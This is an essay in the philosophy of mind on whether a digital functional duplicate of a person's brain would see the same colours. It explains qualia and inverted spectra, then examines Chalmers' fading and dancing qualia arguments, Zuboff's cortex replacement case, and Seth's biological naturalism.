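# Would a digital duplicate of a brain see the same colours as the original?

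## What the question asks

A digital duplicate of a brain is a digital system built to share that brain's functional organization (roughly, the pattern in which its parts affect one another) and its current state. Nobody has built one. Philosophers of mind use the idea to ask whether conscious experience depends only on how a brain works or also on what it is made of. Colour is their usual test case. Suppose Ruth and her digital duplicate look at the same apple. Both call it red, group it with tomatoes rather than limes, and hesitate over the same shade of reddish orange. Does the apple look the same to both of them? In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it does. Others hold that the duplicate might see a different colour, or that it would have no experience at all.

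### Experience, words and sorting

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia (singular: quale). Alex Byrne's *Inverted Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces them with the example of a person who sees a vermilion, a crimson and a turquoise patch in turn. Seeing the crimson patch feels more like seeing the vermilion one than like seeing the turquoise one. The crimson and vermilion experiences share a quality that the turquoise experience lacks, and that quality recurs when the person looks at blood or strawberries. The question about the apple concerns this shared quality.

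Some writers use "qualia" in a stronger sense. Frank Jackson used it for properties that no amount of physical information includes, and Daniel Dennett, who wanted to get rid of the notion, took it to mean something ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehended. Ruth's case doesn't depend on either of these senses. In the thin sense, as Byrne remarks, the claim that experiences have qualia is fairly harmless.

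"Red experience" also needs a fixed meaning. Chalmers uses it as shorthand for the kind of colour experience he usually has when he looks at red objects. Here it means the kind Ruth usually has when she looks at red objects, whether we are describing her or her duplicate. If we defined it separately for the duplicate, by what the duplicate usually experiences, any duplicate with colour experience would have "red experiences" when looking at red apples, whatever those experiences were like, and the answer would be yes by definition.

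The duplicate's word can't settle the question, because people learn colour words from objects they can all point to. A child learns "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, and she will use the word correctly as long as those things look alike to her and different from grass. Her correct use doesn't show how they look to her. The classic version of this point is in Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689). Imagine that violets produce in one man the idea that marigolds produce in another, and the other way round. Each man would still call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and could tell them apart for any practical purpose, because each kind of flower would regularly look the same way to him. Locke thought that nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there. He was nevertheless inclined to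 think that the same object produces very nearly the same idea in most people, and he judged the contrary supposition to be of little use even if someone could prove it.

Philosophers now call Locke's case the inverted spectrum. Locke was probably wrong to think that such a swap would be undetectable, because the colours that people see are not arranged symmetrically. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, and people can distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Suppose an otherwise normal woman had every hue swapped for its opposite. She would judge the most vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid ones she calls "yellow", and a careful examiner would notice. Defenders of the thought experiment reply by imagining subjects with different colour vision. Sydney Shoemaker pointed to vision in black, white and grey,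 where he thought an inversion would be undetectable, and Ned Block to creatures much like humans whose colour experience lacks these asymmetries. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that every possible range of colour qualities must be asymmetrical somewhere.

Smaller differences between people have been documented. Byrne cites a 1968 experiment in which Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 subjects to find the green that looked neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, even though a light only 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. Two people with normal colour vision can therefore look at the same patch and have somewhat different experiences. But these differences affect which light each person picks, which is how Hurvich and his colleagues found them.

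Sorting tests show how a person's colour experiences relate to one another, and among ordinary humans they rule out many inversions. They can't show whether Ruth's duplicate sees the same colours as Ruth, because it makes every choice and judgement that she would make. Anyone who thinks it sees different colours must suppose a difference that no test of this kind could detect.

### Functional organization

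Matching behaviour would not by itself make something a duplicate. A machine might produce Ruth's answers by looking each one up in an enormous table, with nothing inside it that works as her brain works. A duplicate has to match the inner workings as well, and Chalmers defines what has to match in three steps. To specify a functional organization, one gives

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
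- rules of dependence, which fix how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' previous states.

The specification leaves out what the components are and what their states consist in.

A toy network shows how this works. It has three components, A, B and C, and each can be on or off. Its only input is red light, which is either present or absent, and its only output is a signal that stands for the word "red". At each moment, A is on if red light was arriving the moment before, B is on if A was on the moment before, and C is on if A and B were both on the moment before. The network gives its signal if C was on the moment before. With everything off at the start and a steady red light, the network runs as follows.

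| Moment | Red light | A | B | C | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | present | off | off | off | no |
| 1 | present | on | off | off | no |
| 2 | present | on | on | off | no |
| 3 | present | on | on | on | no |
| 4 | present | on | on | on | yes |

If the light lasts for only one moment, A goes off just as B comes on, C never comes on, and the network stays silent. In effect, the network detects red light that lasts longer than one moment.

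This system could be built in two ways. In the first version, A, B and C are neurons, and "on" means that the neuron fires within a given hundredth of a second. In the second, they are chips, and "on" means that a voltage is above a threshold. If the parts of each system affect one another according to the rules, the two systems have the same functional organization but little else in common.

To keep the definition from being too easy to satisfy, Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, also requires the rules to hold for every combination of states and inputs, including those that never occur. The toy network has eight overall states and two possible inputs, so a physical system must follow the rules in sixteen cases. Three lamps on a timer could run through the sequence in the table, but they would not realize the network, because lamp C would still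 come on if lamp A were unscrewed. Chalmers uses this requirement against Hilary Putnam, who had argued that on a definition of this sort almost any object would count as running almost any simple program.

Two further clauses matter for Ruth. The first concerns grain, which is how finely one divides a system into parts and states. At a very coarse grain, a brain is a system of two components, its hemispheres, and plenty of things that we have no reason to think see colours could share an organization that simple. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For the brain he mostly works at the level of single neurons, though he allows that a coarser level might be enough. The second clause requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question, as the two toy networks are when both have A and B on and C off. A twin of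 Ruth who was asleep might have a brain organized exactly like hers, but would not be seeing an apple.

Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share their organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. A digital duplicate is meant to be a functional isomorph of the original brain. Whether a computer running a program could be one is a separate dispute.

Isomorphs do not share all their interesting properties, and Chalmers himself lists some that do not carry over. An aeroplane parked on the ground can keep the same causal pattern among its parts, but it is no longer flying. If someone replaces the parts of a stomach bit by bit with metal that preserves the pattern, at some point it stops digesting food. Other properties do carry over. The neurons and the chips in the example both detect lasting red light. The question is whether colour experience carries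 over like the detection of light or can be lost like digestion.

### The possible answers

One answer is that the duplicate has the same experience of red as Ruth. Chalmers generalizes this answer into a principle of organizational invariance, under which any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks, 2018), a handout for a philosophy course, points out two ways to disagree. One is to grant that the duplicate is conscious but say that its experiences differ from Ruth's. It might have a blue experience where she has a red one. This is the case of inverted qualia, which applies Locke's example of the flowers to a brain and its copy instead of two men. The name is slightly misleading, since the duplicate's colours need only be different in kind from Ruth's, not a neat reversal of them.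 The other way is to say that the duplicate has no experience at all, even though it says "red", picks out the apple and describes its colour in detail. This is the case of absent qualia. On the first view, organization may be enough for some sort of experience, while something else in the system, perhaps a fact about its physiology, determines which sort. On the second, organization is not enough for any experience.

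Other philosophers doubt that anything remains to be settled once the function is fixed. Strict functionalists identify mental states with functional states, which they define by their causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. For them, two creatures that are functionally alike must be mentally alike. They agree with Chalmers that the duplicate sees red, but he thinks something like a law of nature connects organization and experience, while they take the two to be the same thing. A more radical position, which Shoemaker named the Frege-Schlick view, is that one subject can compare her own experiences, but comparing qualia between two subjects makes no sense. On that view the duplicate's experience is neither the same as Ruth's nor different from it, so the question about the apple has no answer.

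### Which kind of possibility

Much of the disagreement over inverted and absent qualia depends on what "possible" means. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. A stone that hangs in the air when someone lets go of it is logically possible but not nomologically possible.

Strict functionalism is a claim about what must be true, so a merely possible counterexample would refute it. Block and Jerry Fodor argued in 1972 that the idea of a functional isomorph with inverted qualia is at least coherent, and they considered this a serious difficulty for functionalism. Critics question whether everything coherent is possible. Byrne gives the example of gold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The idea of gold with an atomic number other than 79 is coherent, because nobody could know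 the number by reflection alone, but on the usual view gold could not have had any other.

Chalmers sets that argument aside. He grants that a duplicate with different colours, or with none, is conceivable, but denies that one could exist under the actual laws of nature. He compares this with physics, where people can conceive of a world without relativity, but that doesn't count against Einstein's theory. The answer about Ruth's duplicate depends on nomological possibility, so a philosopher who defends inverted or absent qualia here needs some reason to think that nature works that way, beyond being able to picture it.

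This also separates the question from the larger one of whether experience is physical. Chalmers distinguishes the strength of the laws that tie experience to physical processes (whether they could have been otherwise) from their shape (which physical properties they involve). The apple case is about shape. A physicalist and a dualist disagree about whether experience is something over and above the physical process, but either can hold that the laws involve only organization, or that they involve chemistry as well.

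### If there were such a duplicate

The question asks what a system with Ruth's organization, in her present state, would experience if it existed. Engineers may never build one, but even proof that such a duplicate cannot exist would not show that it would see different colours. If no chip could do what a neuron does, for example, silicon duplicates would be impossible. Chalmers concludes that silicon would then be irrelevant to his principle, which applies only to systems that share the organization.

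Whether the duplicate would be Ruth is also a separate question. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways a person might leave her biological brain behind. Surgeons might replace it part by part, or technicians might scan it and load the result into a computer. The choice could matter a great deal to whether Ruth survives, since a harmless scan would leave her standing next to her copy, and they cannot both be the woman who walked in. It should matter little to what colour the apple looks, as long as a system's past affects its present experience only through its present make-up, which Chalmers thinks is the reasonable view. If the apple looks the same to both of them, they have two separate experiences of the same kind.

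The two questions can also have different answers because a person can stay the same while the way he sees colours changes. Wittgenstein imagined a man who complains one morning that everything red looks blue to him and everything blue looks red, and who remarks how cold the glowing coals look.

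## The same colours: Chalmers' argument from replaced and switched circuits

Wittgenstein's man notices that his colours have changed and complains about it. Chalmers imagines a woman looking at an apple whose colour changes just as much for her, though she is unable to notice. He argues that if Ruth's duplicate could see different colours from Ruth, this kind of change would have to be possible under the laws of nature. He thinks it almost certainly isn't, so he concludes that the duplicate very probably sees the same red as Ruth.

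Chalmers' principle of organizational invariance implies that Ruth's duplicate has experience and that its experience is of the same kind as hers. He supports the first claim with an argument he calls fading qualia, and both claims with another he calls dancing qualia.

Chalmers turned to arguments of this kind because direct appeals to intuition had ended in a stand-off. Ned Block had imagined the population of China organized like a brain, and thought it bizarre that the country would thereby have a mind. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. His own arguments grant that what his opponent describes is possible, then follow the consequences through a series of small changes to a brain. Each time he reaches a result that isn't contradictory but that he finds very hard to believe.

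Philosophers had already discussed replacing neurons one by one, and Chalmers lists Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), Steven Savitt (1982) and Tom Cuda (1985) among them. Pylyshyn and Savitt were responding to John Searle, who had argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Cuda was attacking what he called neural chauvinism, the view that only neurons can support a mind.

### Fading qualia

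The target of the first argument is absent qualia, the case in which the duplicate has no experience. It has six steps.

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack all experience because its parts are silicon chips instead of neurons.
2. Then there could also be a series of systems leading from the person to the isomorph. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them share the same functional organization.
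3. The person at one end has vivid experience and the isomorph at the other has none. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish at a stroke or dim by degrees.
4. It is implausible that experience vanishes at a stroke.
5. It is also implausible that experience dims by degrees, because a system in the middle would be conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything it was experiencing.
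6. So it is implausible that the isomorph lacks experience.

In the second step of the thought experiment, the first chip has to work among living cells, so it carries tiny converters. They turn electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal for the chip, and turn its output back into the right electrical and chemical form. Once the surgeons have replaced a neighbouring neuron too, they can remove the converters between the two chips and link the chips digitally. As the silicon region grows, it relies on biochemistry only at its edges. By the end, no biochemical mechanism plays an essential role in the brain, though converters still connect it to a body. If glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, turn out to matter for processing, the surgeons replace them as well.

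Chalmers admits that the operation may be technically impossible, perhaps because the chips would not fit in the space. He doesn't think this matters, because gradual replacement will surely be possible between some isomorphs, and it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those.

Step 4 concerns a point in the series where one system has a full field of vivid experience and the next, with a single neuron fewer, has none. Chalmers objects that any place for this point would be arbitrary, with no reason for it to fall at 50 per cent neurons rather than 25. He also objects that it would require a sudden jump in the basic laws of nature, whereas in every fundamental law known so far one quantity depends continuously on another. Even in physical systems where a tiny cause has an enormous effect, intermediate causes have intermediate effects. Experience would therefore still pass through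 intermediate stages, which is the dimming case again.

Chalmers adds that surgeons could switch back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, making a whole field of experience blink on and off. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds this less absurd than it sounds. Some evidence suggests that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we would expect not to notice the gaps, since nobody is there to register them. This somewhat weakens the objection about blinking, but it doesn't answer the objection that the laws would contain sudden jumps.

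The remaining possibility is that experience dims along the series from the original person to his silicon isomorph. Chalmers imagines this person as a spectator at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache, a shouting crowd around him and players in bright red and yellow. Halfway along the series is a system called Joe. If experience dims, Joe sees something like a tepid pink where the original spectator sees bright red. Many of the shades that the spectator can tell apart look alike to Joe. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is only a twinge.

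Joe reports none of this. He has the spectator's functional organization, so he exclaims over the bright red uniforms, claims to see many subtly different reds, and may complain about the noise. He says all this sincerely. If a judgement is a state with a certain role in producing speech and further thought, Joe judges that he sees bright red, because he has a state with that role. Reflection won't correct him, since his reflection follows the same course as the spectator's.

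Chalmers finds it hard to accept that Joe could be conscious and rational yet hopelessly wrong about his own experience. A system with no experience at all might claim to see bright red, but that would be easier to accept, because in a sense nobody is there to be mistaken, whereas Joe is conscious. In the cases we know, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are neither distracted nor irrational. This condition is meant to exclude people with damaged judgement, such as patients who deny that they are blind. Experience does fade in everyday life, for example as a person falls asleep, but her abilities fade with it, and she doesn't think she is wide awake. A dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than ours, and a dog also tells fewer colours apart. Joe's experience would be poorer while his ability to tell colours apart stayed exactly the same.

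An opponent can try to deny that Joe is mistaken about his experience. Searle imagined a patient who knows that she is going blind but hears her own voice say otherwise. Chalmers replies that if the brain's organization is unchanged, there is no room in it for the extra thought that she is going blind. Mogensen proposes instead that in the middle of the series of replacements, it is indeterminate whether Joe has any experience to be wrong about.

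Chalmers' argument looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so eventually a single grain counts as a heap. The puzzle depends on ignoring the unclear cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas Chalmers' argument is about the cases in the middle. He allows that there could be a continuum from full experience to none, but objects to what the systems partway along it would be like. He doesn't argue that a hundred billion neurons can't make a difference because one neuron never can.

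If the argument works for silicon, it works for stranger materials too. Surgeons could replace each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, or with a person of normal size connected by radio. The result would resemble Block's nation. The workers could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one clerk did everything. Chalmers accepts that this system of marks on paper would have experiences, provided that it kept the causal organization, and that the clerk would not share them. Some readers will see this as a reason to examine step 5 more closely.

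### Why fading leaves the colour open

Even if the argument succeeds and Ruth's duplicate has experience, it could have a blue experience where Ruth has a red one. Chalmers explains why we can't rule this out by running the same argument with a series that leads from red to blue instead of from experience to none.

Along such a series the colour might pass from red through purple to blue. The system in the middle has a purple experience when it looks at an apple, and calls it "red". Unlike Joe, it does see a difference between two shades when it claims to, and the colours it calls vivid are vivid. It uses "red" for a different kind of experience than Ruth does, but one of Locke's two men also used "blue" for a different kind of experience than the other did, and nobody thought he was out of touch with his own mind. The structure of experience stays the same throughout the series, and the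 system's judgements remain true of that structure.

The fading argument therefore shows at most that the duplicate sees something. To conclude that it sees red when it looks at the apple, Chalmers has to show that a change of colour would force someone into a mistake.

### Dancing qualia

If two people see different colours, neither is making a mistake, because neither can compare her experience with the other's. In the dancing qualia argument, surgeons put the source of the difference inside one person's head, so the difference becomes a change in her own experience.

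1. Suppose that two functional isomorphs could have different colour experiences, so that Ruth sees red and her silicon duplicate sees blue.
2. Line up a series of systems between them, in which surgeons have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90.
3. Some two neighbours in this line must have noticeably different colour experiences.
4. Take the silicon circuit that distinguishes the second neighbour from the first. Install a copy in the first as a backup, with a switch that selects either the original neural circuit or the silicon one.
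5. Flip the switch. The first neighbour now has the colour experience of the second, so her experience changes noticeably in kind.
6. Her functional organization is just what it would have been without the flip, so she cannot notice the change.
7. But a rational and attentive subject can notice a large change in her own experience.
8. So it is very implausible that two isomorphs have different colours.

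The third step is to count the jumps between neighbouring systems. The line has eleven systems, with Ruth at one end and her duplicate at the other, so there are ten jumps. Red and blue are too far apart to be connected by ten unnoticeable jumps, so at least one must be big enough to notice. This is true whether the colours change smoothly through purple, pass through hues that no human has seen, or stay red for nine jumps and turn blue at the last.

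A difference between two experiences is "noticeable" here if it is large enough that one person who had both would ordinarily be able to tell them apart. At the third step, the two experiences still belong to separate systems.

Chalmers calls the second neighbour Bill and, for simplicity, uses himself as the first. Here Ruth takes his place. She and Bill are alike except that a small region of her brain is made of neurons and the same region of his is made of chips. We can suppose that an apple looks red to Ruth and blue to Bill, though a smaller difference would do if it were noticeable.

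The argument doesn't guarantee that the pair is near Ruth's end of the line. If the large jump falls between 40 and 50 per cent, the person with the switch in her head is already two-fifths silicon. She is still conscious and rational, so step 7 is meant to cover her. But everything we know about how well people notice changes in their experience comes from people with fully biological brains, and an opponent could ask why it should apply to her. If colour experience depends mainly on one small area, the surgeons can lessen this worry by replacing that area first, so that the subject is an otherwise biological Ruth.

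The backup circuit receives the same incoming signals as the neural one, so the two are always in corresponding states, but only one of them sends signals to the rest of the brain. Before the flip, that is the neural circuit. Ruth presumably still sees red, because the silicon circuit plays no part in her processing. After the flip, the silicon circuit takes over, and Ruth is the same as Bill in every respect that matters. She still has a piece of disconnected neural tissue, but the surgeons could just as well destroy it. Bill sees blue, so Ruth now does too. If the surgeons flip the switch back and forth, the apple alternates between red and blue for her, which is why Chalmers describes her experience as dancing.

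### Why no new judgement can arise

The earlier toy network shows why the flip goes unnoticed. Suppose its components are neurons, and an engineer places a chip beside B that, like B, comes on whenever A was on the moment before. At moment 3 the engineer switches from the neuron to the chip. Component C comes on if A and its partner (B or the chip) were both on. They were, so C behaves as it would have without the switch, and the signal for "red" follows at moment 4 as before. The network could register the switch only if C or the output behaved differently, and under the rules neither does.

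Ruth's brain is vastly larger, but the same reasoning applies. The rest of her brain receives the same signals at the same moments as it would have from the neural circuit, so it does everything it would have done. It forms the same memories, directs her attention to the same things and prepares the same words. She doesn't flinch, her attention doesn't waver, and she has no tendency to say that something odd has happened. She would notice nothing even if we asked her to stare at the apple and watch for the slightest change of colour while we flipped the switch twenty times, so inattention can't explain her failure to notice, as it could if she had been looking the other way.

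So far the argument covers only what Ruth does and how her brain works, so one might object that she could still notice the change privately, in a thought that affects nothing. If a judgement is a functional state, she can't notice it this way, because she has gained no new functional state. Chalmers adds that the objection has little appeal even for someone who rejects that account of judgement. Swapping one circuit for another with the same organization would have to produce a new thought, such as "my qualia just flipped", that nothing in the processing reflects. This could happen only if the mind were detached from the brain's processing.

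### The noticing principle

The premise at step 7, which may be called the noticing principle, is that a rational, attentive subject can notice a large change in her own experience. The earlier steps show that someone who believes the colours would differ must accept that a person could stare at an apple while it went from looking red to looking blue and be unable to tell. They do not make such dancing qualia any less likely, so an opponent who finds this consequence acceptable can agree with everything up to step 6 and stop there. The noticing principle is what makes the odd consequence a reason to reject the supposition.

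Chalmers proposes the principle as a claim about how minds work in the actual world. He doesn't claim that denying it is contradictory, although he thinks the dancing case is so extreme that it is "only just logically possible". He believes the principle because the alternative would separate what people experience from what they can think about their experience, more than Joe's case does. He also warns that without the principle we could not rule out that our own colours are dancing now.

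Performing the operation would not provide independent support for Chalmers' argument. Ruth would report a constant red, and Chalmers says that in her position he would be even more convinced that organization determines experience. But her organization fixes what she says, so she would give the same report if her colours were dancing. He is right that we know the result in advance, which is why it can't decide between the two hypotheses. The argument therefore depends on how much confidence the noticing principle deserves without the experiment.

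The switch can also be used to argue against absent qualia. If the duplicate at the far end of the line has no experience, two neighbours somewhere along it must differ noticeably in experience, perhaps one with vivid colours and the other with tepid ones. Switching between their circuits would make a person's colours brighten and fade without her noticing. So if the dancing qualia argument succeeds, it supports both parts of organizational invariance on its own.

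### The gaps Chalmers admits

Ten unnoticeable jumps can't lead from red to blue, but they might lead from a dark red to a slightly darker one. Suppose that Ruth's duplicate sees the slightly darker red. Then there may be no two neighbours that differ enough for the difference to be noticed, and we would expect Ruth to miss the flip. Chalmers concedes that his argument doesn't exclude an inversion this mild.

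Chalmers could exclude more by replacing a bigger share of the brain at each step, since the whole difference would then be divided into fewer, larger jumps. But personal identity limits how much he can replace at once. If the switch exchanged half of Ruth's brain, an opponent could say that flipping it creates a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change because she was not there before. Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 per cent might be safe.

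| Share of the brain switched at once | Jumps from Ruth to her duplicate | Colour difference that escapes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | one made up of ten unnoticeable steps |
| 20 per cent | 5 | one made up of five unnoticeable steps |
| 25 per cent | 4 | one made up of four unnoticeable steps |
| 50 per cent | 2 | one made up of two, but the flip may create a new person |

The figures are based on the assumption that every part of the brain is equally important to colour, which is very unlikely. If colour experience depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, flipping one small circuit could produce the entire inversion. The argument would then apply to even the mildest noticeable difference between Ruth and her duplicate, with no risk to her identity. So the size of this gap is partly a question for neuroscience. Chalmers isn't much troubled by whatever gap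 remains, because he would find it odd if nature allowed only tiny inversions, and if it did, isomorphs would differ too slightly to be interesting.

Surgeons also can't put one of the duplicate's circuits into Ruth's head and expect the rest to work if the duplicate runs much faster or slower than she does. But they can build a version of the duplicate that runs at her speed and take the circuit from that. The original duplicate could then see different colours from Ruth only if changing a system's speed changes the colours it sees. Chalmers thinks it would be quite arbitrary for a change in speed to do this when nothing else could.

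A switch can't change a person's past either, so the dancing argument can't rule out that the past affects which colours a person sees. Suppose two physically identical twins see different colours because of where they were born, so that the one born in the northern hemisphere sees red and the one born in the southern sees green. Chalmers finds this implausible, because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain or in anything near it. But a digital duplicate does have a very different history from the original, so anyone who believed in such an influence could still say that Ruth and her duplicate see different colours.

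The noticing principle also covers only experience the subject is attending to. Colours at the edge of Ruth's vision might change without her noticing, so the argument does not rule out that those colours depend on material while the colours at the centre depend on organization. An inverted green at the edge would then presumably flip back to red as soon as she turned her attention to it. Chalmers finds such a theory extremely unsatisfying. It also would not help anyone who thinks the duplicate sees the apple as blue, since the duplicate is looking straight at it.

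Chalmers responds to all these gaps by arguing that a world containing the remaining possibilities would be arbitrary. The switching case itself doesn't exclude them. His reason is respectable in science, where people prefer simple laws, but it is different in kind from the noticing principle, and weaker for anyone who already suspects that the brain's chemistry matters.

### A law of nature

Chalmers calls his case a plausibility argument. He doesn't think proof is possible on this subject, where nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that only one conscious being exists. He compares his two cases with Schrödinger's cat, an imaginary cat that seems, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, to be neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The thought experiment doesn't refute any interpretation, but each has to account for it, and some do so more plausibly than others. Similarly,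 a philosopher can still believe in inverted qualia after hearing about the switch, but the belief is harder to defend.

Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that functional organization is enough for experience under the actual laws of nature, but that experience need not be the same thing as organization. He gives two reasons why his arguments can't establish more, one of which is that fading and dancing qualia are intelligible, even if implausible. Some philosophers would dispute this because they define qualia as things whose differences a subject can notice, which would make dancing qualia contradictory.

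His second reason would hold even if they were right. Let F be the functional organization and present state of Ruth's brain. The reasoning about her duplicate then has this form.

- Ruth has F, and she has a red experience.
- If one system with F has a red experience, every system with F does.
- So her duplicate has a red experience.

Even if the impossibility of dancing qualia made the second line a necessary truth, the first line would still be a contingent fact about the actual world. For all the argument shows, brains with organization F might have produced no experience under other laws, in which case their duplicates would have produced none either. So the conclusion holds only as a matter of natural law. Defining experience by its function would make the first line necessary too, but that would assume the stronger kind of functionalism that the argument was supposed to support.

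Physicalists and dualists can both accept this conclusion. Chalmers expects invariance to follow from a finished theory of consciousness, and doesn't regard it as a basic law. Such a theory would explain which kinds of organization produce which experiences.

### Zuboff's replaced visual cortex

In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff reaches a stronger conclusion from a similar operation. He imagines that surgeons replace a person's visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with a device made of wires and transistors. He stipulates that the device sends the rest of the brain exactly the impulses that the tissue would have sent. The person must then speak, act and think as she would have without the operation. Zuboff argues that her visual experience must also be the same. If things looked different to her, or had gone dark, she would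 or at least might say so, and the stipulation guarantees that she won't.

In Zuboff's most telling version of the argument, a surgeon replaces only the left half of a patient's visual cortex with a gadget one night, and she wakes up knowing nothing about it. In humans, each half processes the opposite side of the visual field. Suppose that the gadget gives her different colours. The right-hand side of a page would then look quite unlike the left-hand side, but all day she would treat the two as looking the same, which Zuboff thinks is absurd.

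An objector might reply that people with inverted colours could behave just as we do. Zuboff answers that an inversion could escape notice only if it were total, affecting the colours a person remembers and imagines as well as those she sees. The half-cortex gadget can't produce a total inversion, because the rest of the brain is unchanged. Any new colours on the right would clash with her memories and the colours on the left.

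He tests the idea on an imaginary chemical theory of colour. Suppose that red experiences depend on a chemical x in the visual cortex and blue experiences on a chemical y, and that the two chemicals could swap roles without affecting the rest of the brain. Then they could swap roles in only one half of the cortex. A red apple on one side of the visual field would look the way a blue one looks on the other, but the person would judge two red apples, one on each side, to be the same colour. He also rejects the theory on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection can act on how the visual cortex affects the rest of the brain, but not on details that make no difference to it. If colours depended on such details, nothing would have kept them orderly, so we would expect them to be disordered.

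Zuboff's case also bears on Chalmers' claim that a gradual series can't be used against inverted colours. Chalmers assumes that the systems in the middle have mild inversions that preserve the structure of experience. But if surgeons replace one half of the visual cortex before the other, and the material determines the colour, a system in the middle has two clashing sets of colours side by side. Like Joe, it would be wrong about its own experience, since it would judge that things look alike when they look different to it. The comparison doesn't depend on remembering how the apple looked a moment ago, because both colours are present at once.

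Chalmers takes the link between function and experience to be a law of nature, but Zuboff holds that sameness of function logically determines sameness of experience. He argues that nobody could honestly report that two things look alike on the basis of an experience in which they look different. He contrasts this with a real condition in which, after damage to the connection between the visual cortex and the speech centre, a patient may find her way around by sight while sincerely saying that she can't see. In Zuboff's view, one part of her functioning has been disconnected from another, which is possible, whereas in the gadget case a function would have to be disconnected from the experience on which it is based. But if the patient's report is based on the impulses that reach her speech centre, and her experience merely accompanies some of the processing, then a report that doesn't fit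 the experience is strange but not contradictory. Zuboff therefore needs a premise about what reports are based on, and someone who thinks that the material matters may well reject it.

### The order of strength

In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia a much stronger argument than fading qualia. He thought an opponent might reluctantly accept Joe, but would find it far harder to accept a subject who can't notice something as sudden and striking as a colour switching back and forth. He repeated this judgement in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Mogensen reports that Chalmers now regards fading qualia as the stronger argument, citing a footnote in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), but doesn't mention a reason for the change.

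The change matters more to whether the duplicate sees the apple as red than to whether silicon systems can be conscious. Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out the duplicate seeing the apple as blue. If it is now the better argument, Chalmers has a stronger case that the duplicate sees something than that it sees red.

Chalmers' later public statements concentrate on whether a duplicate would have any experience at all. *Précis of Reality+*, his summary of his 2022 book about virtual worlds, includes the claim that artificial systems can be conscious. In a podcast interview about the book, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he returns to the replacement of neurons by chips and argues that consciousness would survive it. He says he would have his own brain replaced gradually, perhaps ten neurons at a time, and stay awake to watch.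 He adds that he could be wrong, because nobody understands consciousness, and that it would be wise to keep some people biological in case the others turned out to experience nothing.

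## Different colours or none: views on which the material matters

Several philosophers and scientists think experience depends on living tissue, and if they are right, keeping some people biological is a sensible precaution. Their theories mostly imply that Ruth's digital duplicate sees no colours at all. Others think experience depends on the inner nature of matter, which is more compatible with the duplicate seeing different colours from Ruth. Anyone who rejects organizational invariance for either reason also has to explain what happens to Ruth's experience while surgeons replace her neurons one by one.

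### Experience as a kind of brain activity

Mogensen explains the biological view by comparing experience with water. Water is the liquid form of H2O, so another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water even if it filled the rivers and quenched thirst just as well. Similarly, on a biological theory, experience is a particular organization of activity in neural tissue, so the same organization in silicon would not be experience.

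The comparison with water clarifies the view but doesn't support it. Chemists identify water with H2O because its molecular structure explains how it behaves. We can't single out Ruth's neural tissue in the same way, because her duplicate has none and behaves exactly as she does. A biological theorist needs some other reason to think the tissue matters.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception on which the brain constantly predicts the signals coming from the senses and revises its predictions to reduce their mismatch with the actual signals. On this theory, a person's experience is the brain's current best guess about the causes of those signals. When Ruth looks at the apple, its redness is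 part of that guess.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, and these predictions are more useful for controlling the body than for finding out about it. For example, a predicted blood pressure can work as a target that the body adjusts itself to reach. Seth suggests that prediction may have first evolved to keep organisms alive. Each cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding its own parts and the boundary around them, which biologists call autopoiesis. A computer, like a car factory, doesn't make itself. Seth argues that in a living brain there is therefore no clear line between the process of prediction and the material that carries it out. He leans towards a strong version of the view, on which the functions that matter for experience may include their material by definition, as digestion includes real food.

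He also appeals to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory according to which a cell maintaining itself and a brain making guesses both reduce the same kind of quantity. He acknowledges that the theory's larger claims are disputed.

Seth's argument is more convincing for moods and emotions than for colour. These feel good or bad, which makes sense if they are part of how the body regulates itself. Colour seems to belong with the brain's guesses about the outside world, and it is less obvious why those should need a metabolism. Seth answers that a formless feeling of being alive may underlie every other experience. If so, a system without that feeling could not see red. But he presents this as a possibility, and says his whole case may be wrong. He also points out that every conscious system we know of is alive, but all of them also have brains or nervous systems organized in certain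 ways, so the observation fits Chalmers' view equally well.

Nathan Gardels (2026) reports in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen prize for an English-language essay challenging the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness.

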